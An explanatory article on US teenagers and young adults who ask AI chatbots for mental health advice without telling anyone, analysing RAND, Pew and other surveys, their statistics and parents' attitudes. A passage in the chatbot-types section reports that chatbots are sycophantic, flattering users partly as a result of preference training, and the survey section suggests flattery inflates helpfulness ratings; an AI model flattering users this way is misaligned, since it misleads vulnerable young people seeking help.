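# Teenagers who ask AI chatbots for mental health advice and do not tell their parents

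## What young people ask chatbots, and how their silence became news

Young people in the United States use AI chatbots, computer programs that converse in ordinary language, for schoolwork, looking things up and fun. A growing minority also ask them how to cope when they feel low or anxious. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 63.3% of those had told no one. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the survey, and the medical journal *JAMA Pediatrics* published the results on 1 June 2026.

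"Mental health advice" sounds more clinical than what the researchers asked about. According to the study's press release, RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), they asked about advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed". For an earlier version of the survey, reported in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) chose everyday words so that 12-year-olds would understand them.

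Suppose a 15-year-old has quarrelled with her best friend at school. Still awake at midnight, she describes the argument to ChatGPT and asks how to stop going over it in her head and whether she should text first. The program suggests that she write down what she wants to say and leave her phone alone until morning. She would answer yes to RAND's question, even though she is not ill and the conversation is not therapy. Clinicians often hear about conversations like this. In the Child Mind Institute's *AI Chatbots and Teens*, the psychologist Megan Ice gives trouble with a friend as her example of what teenagers bring to a chatbot.

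Someone who had asked a chatbot about wanting to die could also have answered yes. McBain and colleagues did not ask respondents what their conversations were about, so nobody can tell how many of the 19.2% were like the girl with the quarrel. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) repeats this limitation from the paper.

### Three kinds of chatbot

A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, converses on any subject. Neither company built its program to treat mental illness. A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character; on Replika and Character.AI, users make up the character themselves. A purpose-built therapy chatbot is designed to help with stress or low mood, sometimes through exercises from an established treatment. Woebot, for instance, drew on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which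 people learn to notice and question unhelpful patterns of thought.

The encouraging evidence mostly concerns therapy chatbots. Woebot reduced depressive symptoms in college students after two weeks of use, as UMass Chan Medical School summarises the research. But those were students, not 13-year-olds, and Woebot's makers describe it as following rules, whereas ChatGPT composes each reply afresh. In the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), the association warns that the studies suggesting benefits did not include general-purpose chatbots at all. (The advisory has a coarser scheme than the one above. It puts Character.AI in the same group as ChatGPT, because neither company claims to address mental health problems.)

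Therapy chatbots generally avoid making medical claims too. A company that says its chatbot can diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder must show the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, that the chatbot is safe and effective. According to a slide deck on the FDA's website, from 2025 or later, no AI chatbot was yet known to have obtained clearance for such claims.

Young people probably use general-purpose chatbots most, though the evidence is indirect. RAND told respondents that ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Snap's My AI and Character.AI all counted, but did not ask which ones they had used. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician at Brown University and an author of both RAND surveys, said in Brown University School of Public Health's *The AI therapist will see you now* (2025) that "we don't have great data on this", but that his team's sense was that young people mostly used programs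 like ChatGPT.

Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports on a survey by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, which found that 59% of teenagers had used ChatGPT for any purpose, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI and 9% Character.AI. In a Pew survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in the autumn of 2025, 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, but only 12% for emotional support or advice.

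Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents on technology, found in 2025 that 72% of teenagers had used "AI companions" at least once, which seems to contradict the figures above. If only 9% had ever tried Character.AI, then either many more had used other companion products or, as seems likelier, the 72% figure relies on a much broader definition of a companion. The line between companions and other chatbots is blurry in any case, since a teenager can confide in a program sold for writing emails. Ice says that teenagers call ChatGPT "Chat", as though it were a name.

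All these programs can be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with users and flatter them. This comes partly from training, when developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and then adjust the program towards the preferred answers. Mehrotra points out that people will often prefer the answer that calls the user brilliant.

### Not mentioning it and hiding it

Disclosure here means telling another person that one has asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Nondisclosure can take several forms. Baudat, Mantzouranis and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Adolescents Manage Information in the Relationship with Their Parents?*, distinguish keeping a secret, which is deliberately holding something back, from lying, which is giving false information in order to deceive. Both require a conscious decision, unlike merely not mentioning something.

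The girl with the quarrel might never mention the chatbot because it seemed no more worth reporting than a web search. Or she might tell her mother about the quarrel but deliberately leave out the chatbot, combining disclosure and secrecy in one conversation. Baudat and colleagues describe a similar case, in which adolescents tell their parents that friends drank at a party but omit their own drinking. Or her mother might ask what she was typing at midnight, and she might lie and say it was homework.

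RAND would count her among the 63.3% in all these versions, provided she had not told a friend either. It asked respondents whether they used chatbots for advice, how often, how helpful the advice was and whether they had told anyone, but not whether any silence was deliberate. So the claim that "nearly two-thirds of users hide it" is a guess, and quite possibly wrong.

The American Psychological Association lists hiding chatbot use as a sign of over-reliance, along with preferring the chatbot to people. If parents treated every failure to mention a chatbot as hiding it, they would see this warning sign in most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice.

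### The shortage of care

Discussions of why young people ask chatbots for help usually begin with how hard it is to get help from anyone else. The most current national figures come from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a federal agency that surveys more than 60,000 people a year. SAMHSA (2026) estimates from its 2025 survey that 3.7 million adolescents aged 12 to 17, or 15.1%, had a major depressive episode in the previous year. Such an episode is roughly two weeks or more of low mood or lost interest, together with other symptoms such as poor sleep. About 1.6 million of these teenagers (42.3%) received no mental health treatment.

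Depression in this age group has become less common. The Jed Foundation, a youth suicide prevention charity, notes in *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* that 21% had a major depressive episode in 2021. The untreated share has not fallen as well. It was 40% in the 2023 federal survey, the figure McBain and colleagues cited in their first paper.

Clinicians who specialise in children are scarce and very unevenly spread. The University of Washington's *The Distribution of the Youth Behavioral Health Workforce* (2026) counts the psychologists, psychiatrists, counsellors, social workers and specialist nurses who worked with young people as of July 2025. Urban counties had 68.9 per 100,000 children aged 5 to 17, or about one for every 1,450. Rural counties had 33.7, or about one for every 3,000. Half of all US counties had none, as did 87.2% of the most remote rural counties.

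The last two figures somewhat overstate the shortage. Counties with no listed clinicians tend to have few children, so half of the counties contain far fewer than half of the children. The count also relies on a national register of clinicians who bill for their services, so it leaves out anyone who takes only cash or bills under an employer's number. By this method, 79.8% of counties have no school counsellor. Yet the Stanford psychiatrist Darja Djordjevic, in Science News Explores' *What to know about using AI chatbots for therapy*, says that most schools have a counsellor students can talk to. Presumably a counsellor on a school's payroll has little reason to register for billing. The comparison between town and country is more reliable than the absolute numbers, although clinicians who travel to rural clinics make that less accurate too.

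A broader official measure covers patients of all ages. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, the government generally designates a mental health shortage area where there are at least 30,000 residents for each psychiatrist, or 20,000 where need is unusually high. About 137 million people lived in such areas at the end of 2025, and practitioners there met 27% of the need, according to KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)*. In 2024, about 122 million people lived in them.

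Many of the 1.6 million depressed teenagers who go untreated do not think they need treatment. In 2024, 42.4% of untreated depressed adolescents felt an unmet need, according to the National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *Numbers Don’t Lie*, so most did not. Among teenagers who wanted treatment but did not get it, the most common reason in the 2025 survey, according to the Jed Foundation, was the belief that they should be able to handle things on their own (87%), which more clinicians would do little to change.

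Mehrotra argues that for most Americans who need help, the real question is "should I do nothing or should I go to a chatbot?", rather than whether to use a chatbot or a therapist. The shortage figures give him a good deal of support. They explain less about the girl with the quarrel, who would not have seen a therapist about it and could not have reached one at that hour anyway. They also don't fit easily with RAND's finding that young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot, which means at least some use chatbots in addition to care.

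### From a first survey to advice for parents

RAND ran its first survey in February and March 2025, and *JAMA Network Open*, a sister journal of *JAMA Pediatrics*, published the results on 7 November of that year. McBain and colleagues found that 13.1% of young people had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. They also reported how often these young people asked and how helpful they found the answers, but not whether anyone else knew, so the news that autumn was about chatbot use.

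In the same month, the American Psychological Association issued its advisory, strongly recommending that people tell their health providers which chatbots and apps they were using. RAND was already conducting its second survey at the time, and had added a question about disclosure.

Headlines on 1 June 2026 covered both the growth in chatbot use and the users' silence about it. In RAND's press release, McBain called both the speed of growth and the fact that most users were telling no one "attention-grabbing". Jonathan Cantor, a co-author, concluded that adults should start conversations about how young people use these tools. The next day, Psychiatric News' *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026) mentioned the silence in its opening sentence.

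Clinicians commented on the story over the summer, mostly addressing parents. On 10 June a physician, Dr. McGeorge, discussed the risks and what parents could do about them in ClickOnDetroit's *Experts warn about risks as teens rely on AI chatbots* (2026). On 10 July the child psychiatrist Steven Schlozman recommended curiosity over panic in University of Vermont Health's *When Teens Turn to Chatbots for Connection* (2026). *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026), published on 27 August, is a guide to keeping children safe that opens with a girl lying awake at 2 a.m. over trouble with a friend. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), a commentary by one of the study's authors, addressed lawmakers and called for rules. It first appeared in the health news outlet STAT on 2 July.

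On 14 September the Salt Lake City broadcaster KSL covered the survey in *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI for mental health*. The survey responses were ten months old by then. The report centres on Todd Thatcher, a psychiatrist and vice president of medical services at Valley Behavioral Health, who urged parents to ask and listen instead of lecturing.

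## What the survey asked and what it found

In November 2025, RAND invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21 to take an online survey, and 1,009 (58.4%) completed it. They all belonged to a panel, a group of people who have agreed to take surveys from time to time. RAND's press release identifies it as the American Youth Panel. AJMC names another RAND panel, the American Life Panel, but the youth panel seems more likely because it covers exactly these ages and has roughly 2,000 members.

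RAND launched the youth panel in 2024 and recruited young people and their parents by address-based sampling, according to its *Preparing Students for What Comes Next* (2026). This means drawing home addresses at random and contacting the people who live there. An open online poll would be a bad way to count chatbot users, because people who spend all day online would be the most likely to see it.

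Choosing addresses at random does not correct for people who decline to take part, and 718 of those invited did not complete the survey. The 58.4% completion rate also does not count households that declined to join RAND's panel. McBain and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results, though it is hard to say in which direction. Teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents might skip a survey their parents know about, or answer it untruthfully, in which case the true figures for both using chatbots and not telling parents would be higher. But people who enjoy chatbots may also be more willing to fill in online questionnaires, in which case the true figure for use would be lower.

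### How 1,009 people stand for 42.8 million

Some groups answer surveys more readily than others, so even a random sample over-represents them. Researchers correct for this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'.

In RAND's first survey, people aged 18 to 21 made up only 13.9% of respondents (147 of 1,058) but 37.0% of the target population. To correct for this, McBain and colleagues weighted each of these older respondents to represent about 103,000 people on average, and each younger one to represent about 28,000. In the November survey, the average respondent represented about 42,000 people, and the weights summed to 42.8 million.

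Weighting makes a sample resemble the country in characteristics such as age and sex, but it does not correct for the difference if the 16-year-olds who answered were happier or more talkative than those who did not.

### What users reported

RAND asked about frequency, helpfulness and disclosure only if respondents had asked a chatbot for advice. It asked all respondents whether they had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months.

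Estimates of how many people use chatbots this way depend heavily on the definition. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Common Sense Media's 72% for AI companions with one AI developer's estimate that 0.01% of messages in a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and suggests that the two figures may not measure the same thing. RAND asked about advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which is much broader than the developer's definition and probably narrower than Common Sense Media's.

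The 19.2% who had asked a chatbot represent about 8.2 million young people. RAND compares this share with the 19.8% who reported receiving counselling from a mental health professional. The paper cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable, according to KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). The 19.2% includes anyone who typed a single question to ChatGPT two years ago, while counselling usually involves more than a single question.

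Most users (57.2%) asked less than once a month. The other 42.8% were made up of 26.3% who asked at least monthly but less than weekly, 10.8% who asked at least weekly, and 5.8% who asked daily or almost daily. Among all young people, about one in twelve asked at least monthly and about one in ninety asked daily or almost daily. The daily figure is based on perhaps 11 respondents.

McBain and colleagues take the monthly users as a sign that chatbots "may be filling a gap" in emotional support. They may be right, but frequency of use alone isn't enough evidence. Someone with a good therapist and attentive parents could also ask a chatbot something once a month because it is quick.

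Among users, 25% found the advice very helpful, 66.7% somewhat helpful and 8.3% not helpful. The survey recorded users' opinions and did not test the advice, and the researchers suspect that flattery by the chatbots explains some of the approval.

### Whom they told

Among users, 63.3% had told no one, 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult. Users who had told no one therefore make up about 12% of all young people, or 5.2 million.

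The three percentages add up to 107.7% because users could report telling more than one kind of person. Since 63.3% told no one, 36.7% told somebody. The shares for friends and trusted adults add up to 44.4%, so at least 7.7% of users told both. At most 8.7% told a trusted adult but not a friend, which means that nearly half or more of the users who told a trusted adult also told a friend.

It would help to know how many of the silent users were also frequent ones, because a 17-year-old who asks a chatbot about her mood every night without anyone knowing is in a different situation from one who tried it once and forgot. The published totals give only a wide range. At least 6% of users must have been both silent and asking monthly, since the two groups' shares, 63.3% and 42.8%, add up to more than 100%. The overlap could be as high as 43%, so it includes between half a million and 3.5 million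 young people.

McBain and colleagues did not ask users why they had told no one. In a passage quoted by Psychiatric News, they write that asking a chatbot may let young people avoid the stigma of confiding in someone, but this is their interpretation, not something respondents reported. The researchers also did not ask about comparable activities, such as looking up "how to stop feeling anxious" in a search engine. If 63.3% of young people who do that also tell no one, the silence has little to do with chatbots in particular.

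The researchers did not separate therapy chatbots from general-purpose ones either, as Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026) points out. This could matter for disclosure, because if a school counsellor recommends a therapy chatbot to a student, at least one adult knows the student may be using it. Students rarely start using ChatGPT through such a recommendation.

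### How precise the 63.3% is

The disclosure figures describe users only, which makes them less precise than a survey of 1,009 people might suggest. Taking 19.2% of 1,009 gives about 194 users. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people who answered. With p = 0.633 and n = 194, the margin is just under 7 percentage points, which puts the true figure somewhere between about 56% and 70%.

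Weighting widens this range because when a few people's answers count several times as much as everyone else's, an unusual answer from one of them moves the result further. In the first survey, the uneven age weights alone made the sample about as informative as an unweighted one nearly a third smaller. If the same is true of the November survey, the margin grows to about 8 points, and weights for other characteristics would increase it further.

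The number of users may also be somewhat below 194, because the 19.2% is weighted. In the first survey, by McBain and colleagues, 112 of the 1,055 people who answered the question were users. This was 10.6%, but the weighted estimate was 13.1%.

The main finding, that more than half of users told no one, holds even with a margin of error of 10 points. But if a later survey found that, for example, 57% told no one, it would not show that young people had become more open.

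### Did most of them not tell their parents?

RAND counted parents as trusted adults, along with teachers, physicians and others, and did not publish a separate figure for them. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* nevertheless summarises the results by saying that most users "do not tell their parents".

The statement is still true. Only 16.4% of users told any trusted adult, so at least 83.6% did not tell a parent. The 16.4% is about 32 people in the sample, some of whom may have told only a teacher or a doctor.

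The 63.3% are the teenagers who told no one. The share who did not tell their parents is higher, because it also includes those who told a friend but no adult. If the girl who quarrelled with her best friend told another friend what ChatGPT advised, she would not be counted in the 63.3%, even though her mother still would not know.

Many users were adults. It would hardly be surprising if a 20-year-old in a college dormitory didn't tell her parents what she had asked a chatbot. The abstract of McBain and colleagues' paper and RAND's press release both report disclosure only for all users together, so neither shows whether 13-year-olds disclose more than 20-year-olds.

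The other figures put an upper limit on the share of teenage users who told a parent. Becker's Behavioral Health's *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI* reports that 24.1% of respondents aged 18 to 21 had asked a chatbot. If this age group made up 37% of the population, as in the first survey, it accounted for about 46% of users, and teenagers under 18 accounted for the other 54%. Even if every user who told a trusted adult was under 18 and that adult was always a parent, only about 31% of users under 18 would have told a parent, or a little over 40% after allowing for sampling error. So most of these teenagers did not tell their parents either, and the real share who did is probably well below these limits.

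Parents may know about a teenager's chatbot use without being told, for example if a father has seen ChatGPT open on his son's laptop.

### Which young people were likelier to ask

McBain and colleagues report differences between groups as adjusted odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Among female respondents, 25% had asked a chatbot and 75% had not, so the odds were 0.33. Half of the weighted sample was male, so the figure for males must have been about 13%, which gives odds of about 0.15. Dividing 0.33 by 0.15 gives an odds ratio of a little over 2.

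That comparison is unadjusted, so some of the difference could be due to age if the girls and women in the sample were older than the boys and men. The researchers therefore used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding the others constant. They included age, sex, race and ethnicity, region, whether respondents lived in a metropolitan area, and whether they had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health. The adjusted ratio for females compared with males was 2.10, almost the same as the unadjusted one. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.36 to 3.23.

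Unless an outcome is rare, an odds ratio overstates how many times more likely it is in one group than in another. AJMC reports that respondents aged 18 to 21 were "nearly 4 times as likely" as those aged 12 to 14 to have asked a chatbot, based on an adjusted odds ratio of 3.65 (interval 1.98 to 6.74). If 24.1% of the older group had asked, that ratio implies that roughly 8% of the younger group had, which makes the older group about three times as likely to have asked.

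For the overall figure to be 19.2%, roughly 24% of 15- to 17-year-olds must have asked a chatbot, about the same share as among young adults. This estimate is rough because it mixes adjusted and unadjusted numbers, but it suggests that the big increase in use comes at around age 15 rather than at 18.

Of the respondents who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician, 27.7% had asked a chatbot. The adjusted odds ratio of 1.89 (interval 1.18 to 3.03) implies about 17% among the rest. People who feel bad have more reason to do both, so this association does not establish that either leads to the other. McBain and colleagues did not ask about diagnoses, so they could not compare people who were equally unwell. It is also unclear which came first, because the chatbot question covered respondents' whole lives and the physician question covered only six months.

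Among users, Black respondents had 5.45 times the odds of White respondents of asking a chatbot at least monthly. This is the most striking ratio in the survey but also the least precise, with a confidence interval from 1.44 to 20.66. If 35% of White users asked at least monthly, for example, the corresponding share of Black users would be about 75%, but anything from 44% to 92% would be compatible with the data.

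The interval is so wide because it is based on so few people. Black respondents made up about a tenth of the first survey's sample. If they made up a similar share of the November survey's users, the comparison depends on about 20 people. McBain and colleagues suggest that poorer access to professional care, or a belief that professionals respond less well to Black patients' needs, might explain the difference, and they call for more research. Their first survey gives some reason for caution, because it found no significant racial difference in how often users asked, and the Black users in it were much less likely than White users to find the advice helpful. People can return often to something they find unhelpful, but that would be unexpected.

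### How much had changed since the first survey

The two surveys were only eight or nine months apart, although RAND says the first took place a year earlier and several news outlets date it to 2024.

| | First survey | November survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
| Completed | 1,058 of 2,125 (49.8%) | 1,009 of 1,727 (58.4%) |
| Feelings named in the question | sad, angry, nervous | sad, angry, nervous, stressed |
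| Had ever asked | 13.1% (5.4 million) | 19.2% (8.2 million) |
| Users who asked at least monthly | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| Monthly users as a share of all young people | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Users who found the advice helpful | 92.7% | 91.7% |

Between the two surveys, the share of young people who had ever asked a chatbot rose by 6.1 percentage points from 13.1%, a relative increase of about 47%. RAND's press release rounds this down to "more than 40%". AJMC calls it "a 6.1% increase", which confuses percentage points with percent. A 6.1% increase would have raised the share only to 13.9%.

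Allowing for weighting as before, the margin of error on the rise is about 4 points, so the true rise was probably between 2 and 10 points. Use almost certainly grew, but the true relative increase could easily have been 20% or 70% rather than 47%.

Some of the growth may come from changes in the survey. Adding "stressed" to the question probably brought in people who would not have called themselves sad, angry or nervous, such as a student who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam. The researchers also named more programs as examples, including Character.AI and Meta AI. They drew part of the first sample from a panel run by another company, Ipsos. McBain and colleagues could not separate the effects of these changes from real growth.

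Regular use does not seem to have grown. In the first survey, 65.5% of 5.4 million users asked at least monthly, or about 3.5 million people. In November, 42.8% of 8.2 million did, which is also about 3.5 million. On these estimates, the entire increase was in people who asked less than once a month. The figures are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall in regular use, but they are not evidence that millions more young people came to rely on chatbots for emotional support within the year.

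The growth also seems to have come mostly from teenagers under 18. Among 18- to 21-year-olds, the share who had ever asked a chatbot for advice was 22.2% in the first survey and 24.1% in November, a small change given that the earlier figure comes from only 147 respondents. For the overall share to have risen as it did, use among those under 18 must have roughly doubled, from about 8% to about 16%. The first survey had no question about disclosure, so there is no way to tell whether these newer, younger users were more or less open than earlier ones.

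## What parents know and think about it

RAND surveyed young people but not their parents, so it could not find out what parents had noticed on their own. Researchers need answers from both a parent and a child in the same family to learn that.

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,458 pairs of one parent and one teenager aged 13 to 17. The Pew Research Center collected their answers between 25 September and 9 October 2025.

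### Whether parents know their teenager uses chatbots

Of the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots. Pew asked the parents whether, as far as they knew, their teenager ever used them. Among the parents, 51% said yes, 18% said no, 28% were not sure, and 4% had never heard of chatbots.

CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* calls the 13-point difference a "perception gap", but most of the parents who did not say yes were unsure. Only 18% said no, and 36% of teenagers did not use chatbots, so every parent who said no could have been right.

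The 13-point gap may understate the share of parents who were unaware, because a parent who wrongly said yes would cancel out one who had missed real use. If no parent made that mistake, 51 of every 64 teenage users (80%) had a parent who knew. Each mistaken yes would lower that percentage. Pew could settle this by comparing each parent's answer with their own teenager's, but it published only the totals.

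Pew also reached the teenagers through their parents. Of 2,067 eligible parents, 449 did not give permission to contact their child. If parents and children in those families talk less than in most families, the real gap is wider than 13 points.

### Whether they know about emotional support

Pew found that 12% of teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. It asked parents whether they would be okay with their own child doing this, and 18% said yes, but it did not ask whether they thought their child had. Because the 18% measures approval rather than awareness, the survey cannot show a gap between teenagers' use and what parents know about it.

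Parents are probably much less likely to know that their child asks chatbots for mental health advice than to know that their child uses chatbots at all. A mother who has watched her daughter revise for a history test with ChatGPT would correctly tell Pew that her daughter uses chatbots, but might not know that she also asked one for advice at midnight after a quarrel with a friend. According to RAND's figures, at most about four in ten users under 18 had told a parent that they had asked for mental health advice, whereas up to 80% of teenage chatbot users have a parent who knows they use chatbots. The comparison is loose because parents can find out without hearing it from their child.

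Many families have never discussed chatbots. In Pew's survey, 54% of parents said they had talked with their teenager about using them and 42% said they had not. In a Common Sense Media (2026) survey, more than four in ten 9- to 17-year-olds said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety. The polling firm surveyed 1,204 young people in March 2026 and also invited them through their parents, according to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026). The 54% may overstate how many parents would hear about emotional use, since a father who had only warned his son not to let ChatGPT write his essays could truthfully say they had talked about chatbots.

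### What parents object to

Pew asked parents about eight uses of chatbots. Most were okay with their teenager searching for information (79%) or getting help with schoolwork (58%), but only 28% were okay with casual conversation. Emotional support was the only use that a majority rejected, with 58% against and 20% unsure.

Among parents with household incomes under $30,000, 30% would accept a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 18% of those with incomes of $75,000 or more. Black parents were more accepting (27%) than White parents (17%), and Black teenagers were more likely to have used a chatbot this way (21%) than White teenagers (8%). Teenagers may feel freer to do it, or to admit it in a survey, when their parents don't mind. Parents may also mind less once they have seen it help. The margins of error for the smaller groups are 7 or 8 points, so the sizes of these differences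 are uncertain.

*Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) describes a second survey of parents, about AI-powered treatment for their children. In November 2025, Rosemary Martoma of Harvard Medical School and Boston Children's Hospital, with colleagues there and at RAND, asked 572 parents with at least one child aged 5 to 17 how comfortable they were with the idea. Of these parents, 76% answered "not comfortable at all" or "not too comfortable", and about 24% were somewhat or very comfortable. *JAMA Pediatrics* published the results a year later.

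About three-quarters of parents with an opinion were against AI treatment in Martoma's survey and against AI advice in Pew's. The gap between the reported figures, 76% and 58%, is therefore weak evidence that parents dislike AI treatment more than AI advice. Pew let parents say they were not sure, while Martoma and her colleagues apparently reported no undecided parents, since the two answers in their survey add up to 100%. Without Pew's undecided parents, 58 of the remaining 76 were against, which is also 76%. The exact match is partly luck, given how different the questions were.

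Parents in Martoma's survey cared most about accurate diagnosis, the chatbot's empathy, a recommendation from a medical professional, and guarantees of confidentiality and privacy. They cared less about cost, flexible scheduling and waiting times. Those are the main practical advantages of a chatbot where clinicians are scarce, so the usual argument for chatbots, that care is in short supply, may not persuade many parents.

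However, most of these parents were judging a treatment they did not currently need. Powell cites a report that young patients waited an average of four months for an assessment, therapy or medication appointment, and a parent facing such a wait might rank speed higher. Parents whose child had received behavioural therapy in the past year were more comfortable with the idea. Everyday chatbot use by parents or children was not associated with comfort, so parents may not become more comfortable with the idea as they get used to ChatGPT.

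General-purpose chatbots would not meet most of the parents' criteria. Nobody has prescribed ChatGPT to the girl with the quarrel, and she is not asking it for a diagnosis. Her mother might still not object to one conversation about a friend, but neither survey included a question about that. "Emotional support or advice" could suggest anything from a bad day to a suicidal crisis, and parents who pictured the crisis would naturally be more inclined to say no.

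### Younger children and students in distress

RAND's youngest respondents were 12 and Pew's were 13, but chatbot use starts earlier. Common Sense Media surveyed a nationally representative group of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 about their free time and published the results on 27 October 2026. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, including more than a third of 9-year-olds. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. A parent who knows this rule might reasonably but wrongly assume that a 10-year-old does not use them.

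NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covered these results together with a survey by the Jed Foundation, which is the source of the findings about stress, loneliness and mental health. Nearly two-thirds of the Jed Foundation's respondents used AI for schoolwork and also used it as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

That figure is not a national estimate. The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports a sample of more than 5,500 students at 21 schools and school districts, all enrolled with the foundation. Schools that sign up with a suicide prevention charity may differ from others, for example because more of their students have been in difficulty.

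Students who used AI when they were in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health, and more of them had a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data could not show whether AI use contributed to the distress or whether distressed students turned to AI. In either case, parents of teenagers who take their distress to a chatbot have, on average, more reason than other parents to want to know about it.

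### Other countries

Gallup, a polling company, and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Young people in the United States, Canada and Britain showed the least interest in AI overall. In those countries 20% used it daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers, like Anderson, could not tell whether the loneliness or the use of AI as a friend came first.

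The polling firm Ipsos BVA surveyed 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland in early 2026. Nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. According to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 61% with their parents, 68% with friends and 37% with psychologists. A teenager who confides in a chatbot may therefore still find her parents approachable.

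In England, 39% of 11- to 18-year-olds use chatbots for support and 21% find AI easier to talk to than a real person, according to YPulse's *Gen Z’s loneliness crisis is driving many to lean on AI chatbots* (2026). Neither figure measures how many hide this from their parents, since a teenager who finds a chatbot easier to talk to can still tell a parent about using it.

### Why the percentages differ

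Estimates of how many young people turn to AI for personal matters range from 12% to 68%, mostly because researchers asked different questions of different groups.

| Survey | Who answered | What they had used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in McClain and colleagues | 1,458 aged 13–17, US | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Surgo Health and The Jed Foundation | 1,340 aged 13–24, US | Mental health support | 12% |
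| RAND, November 2025 | 1,009 aged 12–21, US | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Gallup, in Gault | About 16,000 aged 15–22, 16 countries | Companionship | 33% |
| Ipsos BVA, in Reuters | 3,800 aged 11–25, four European countries | Discussing intimate or personal matters | Nearly 50% |
| Gallup, in Gault | As above | Advice of any kind | 68% |

Age explains part of the difference between the Pew and RAND figures, because RAND's includes young adults, who were more likely to have asked a chatbot for advice. Among those under 18, RAND's figure was roughly 16%, about 4 points above Pew's, a gap that could be due to chance.

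Wording seems to explain most of the difference between the survey results from RAND and Surgo Health, a research company. They surveyed similar age groups at almost the same time. Surgo Health conducted its interviews in October and November 2025, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. But Surgo Health asked about using AI for mental health support, while RAND listed everyday feelings. A girl who asked a chatbot about a quarrel might well answer no to Surgo Health's question because she doesn't consider a quarrel a mental health matter.

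The same ambiguity applies to the students NPR interviewed. McKenzie Craig, 17, asks a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she feels overwhelmed. Arjun Sharda, 15, was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. Sharda was looking for reassurance, so he would probably count as a user in any of these surveys. Craig might count as one in the Jed Foundation's survey, which included feeling overwhelmed, but not in Pew's.

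Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers found that 72% had tried an AI companion at least once. MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says* reports that just over half used one at least a few times a month. According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a third used companions for social interaction or relationships, and only 12% for emotional or mental health support, the same percentage as in Pew's survey. Roughly 12% to 16% is therefore a better starting estimate than 72% for how many American teenagers seek emotional support from AI.

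### If children expect disapproval

Most parents who have an opinion oppose chatbots for emotional support. Children who know this have a reason not to mention using them. This is an inference, because neither Pew nor RAND asked young people what they thought their parents would say.

Suppose the girl with the quarrel expects her mother to disapprove. Telling her mother could lead to an argument or a ban, while saying nothing avoids both that night. If many teenagers reason this way, those whose parents disapprove most will be the least likely to tell them. These parents may then assume their children don't ask chatbots for such advice, and see no need to bring it up. Some teenagers with tolerant parents would also stay silent, because they can only guess what their parents think if the family has never talked about chatbots.

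A ban might also fail to stop teenagers from using chatbots. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that 44% of teenage AI users have had an AI tool blocked or banned, and that 59% of those switched to a personal device to get around it. Many of these were probably school bans, which are easier to get around than a parent's, but a teenager with a phone can get around a parent's ban too.

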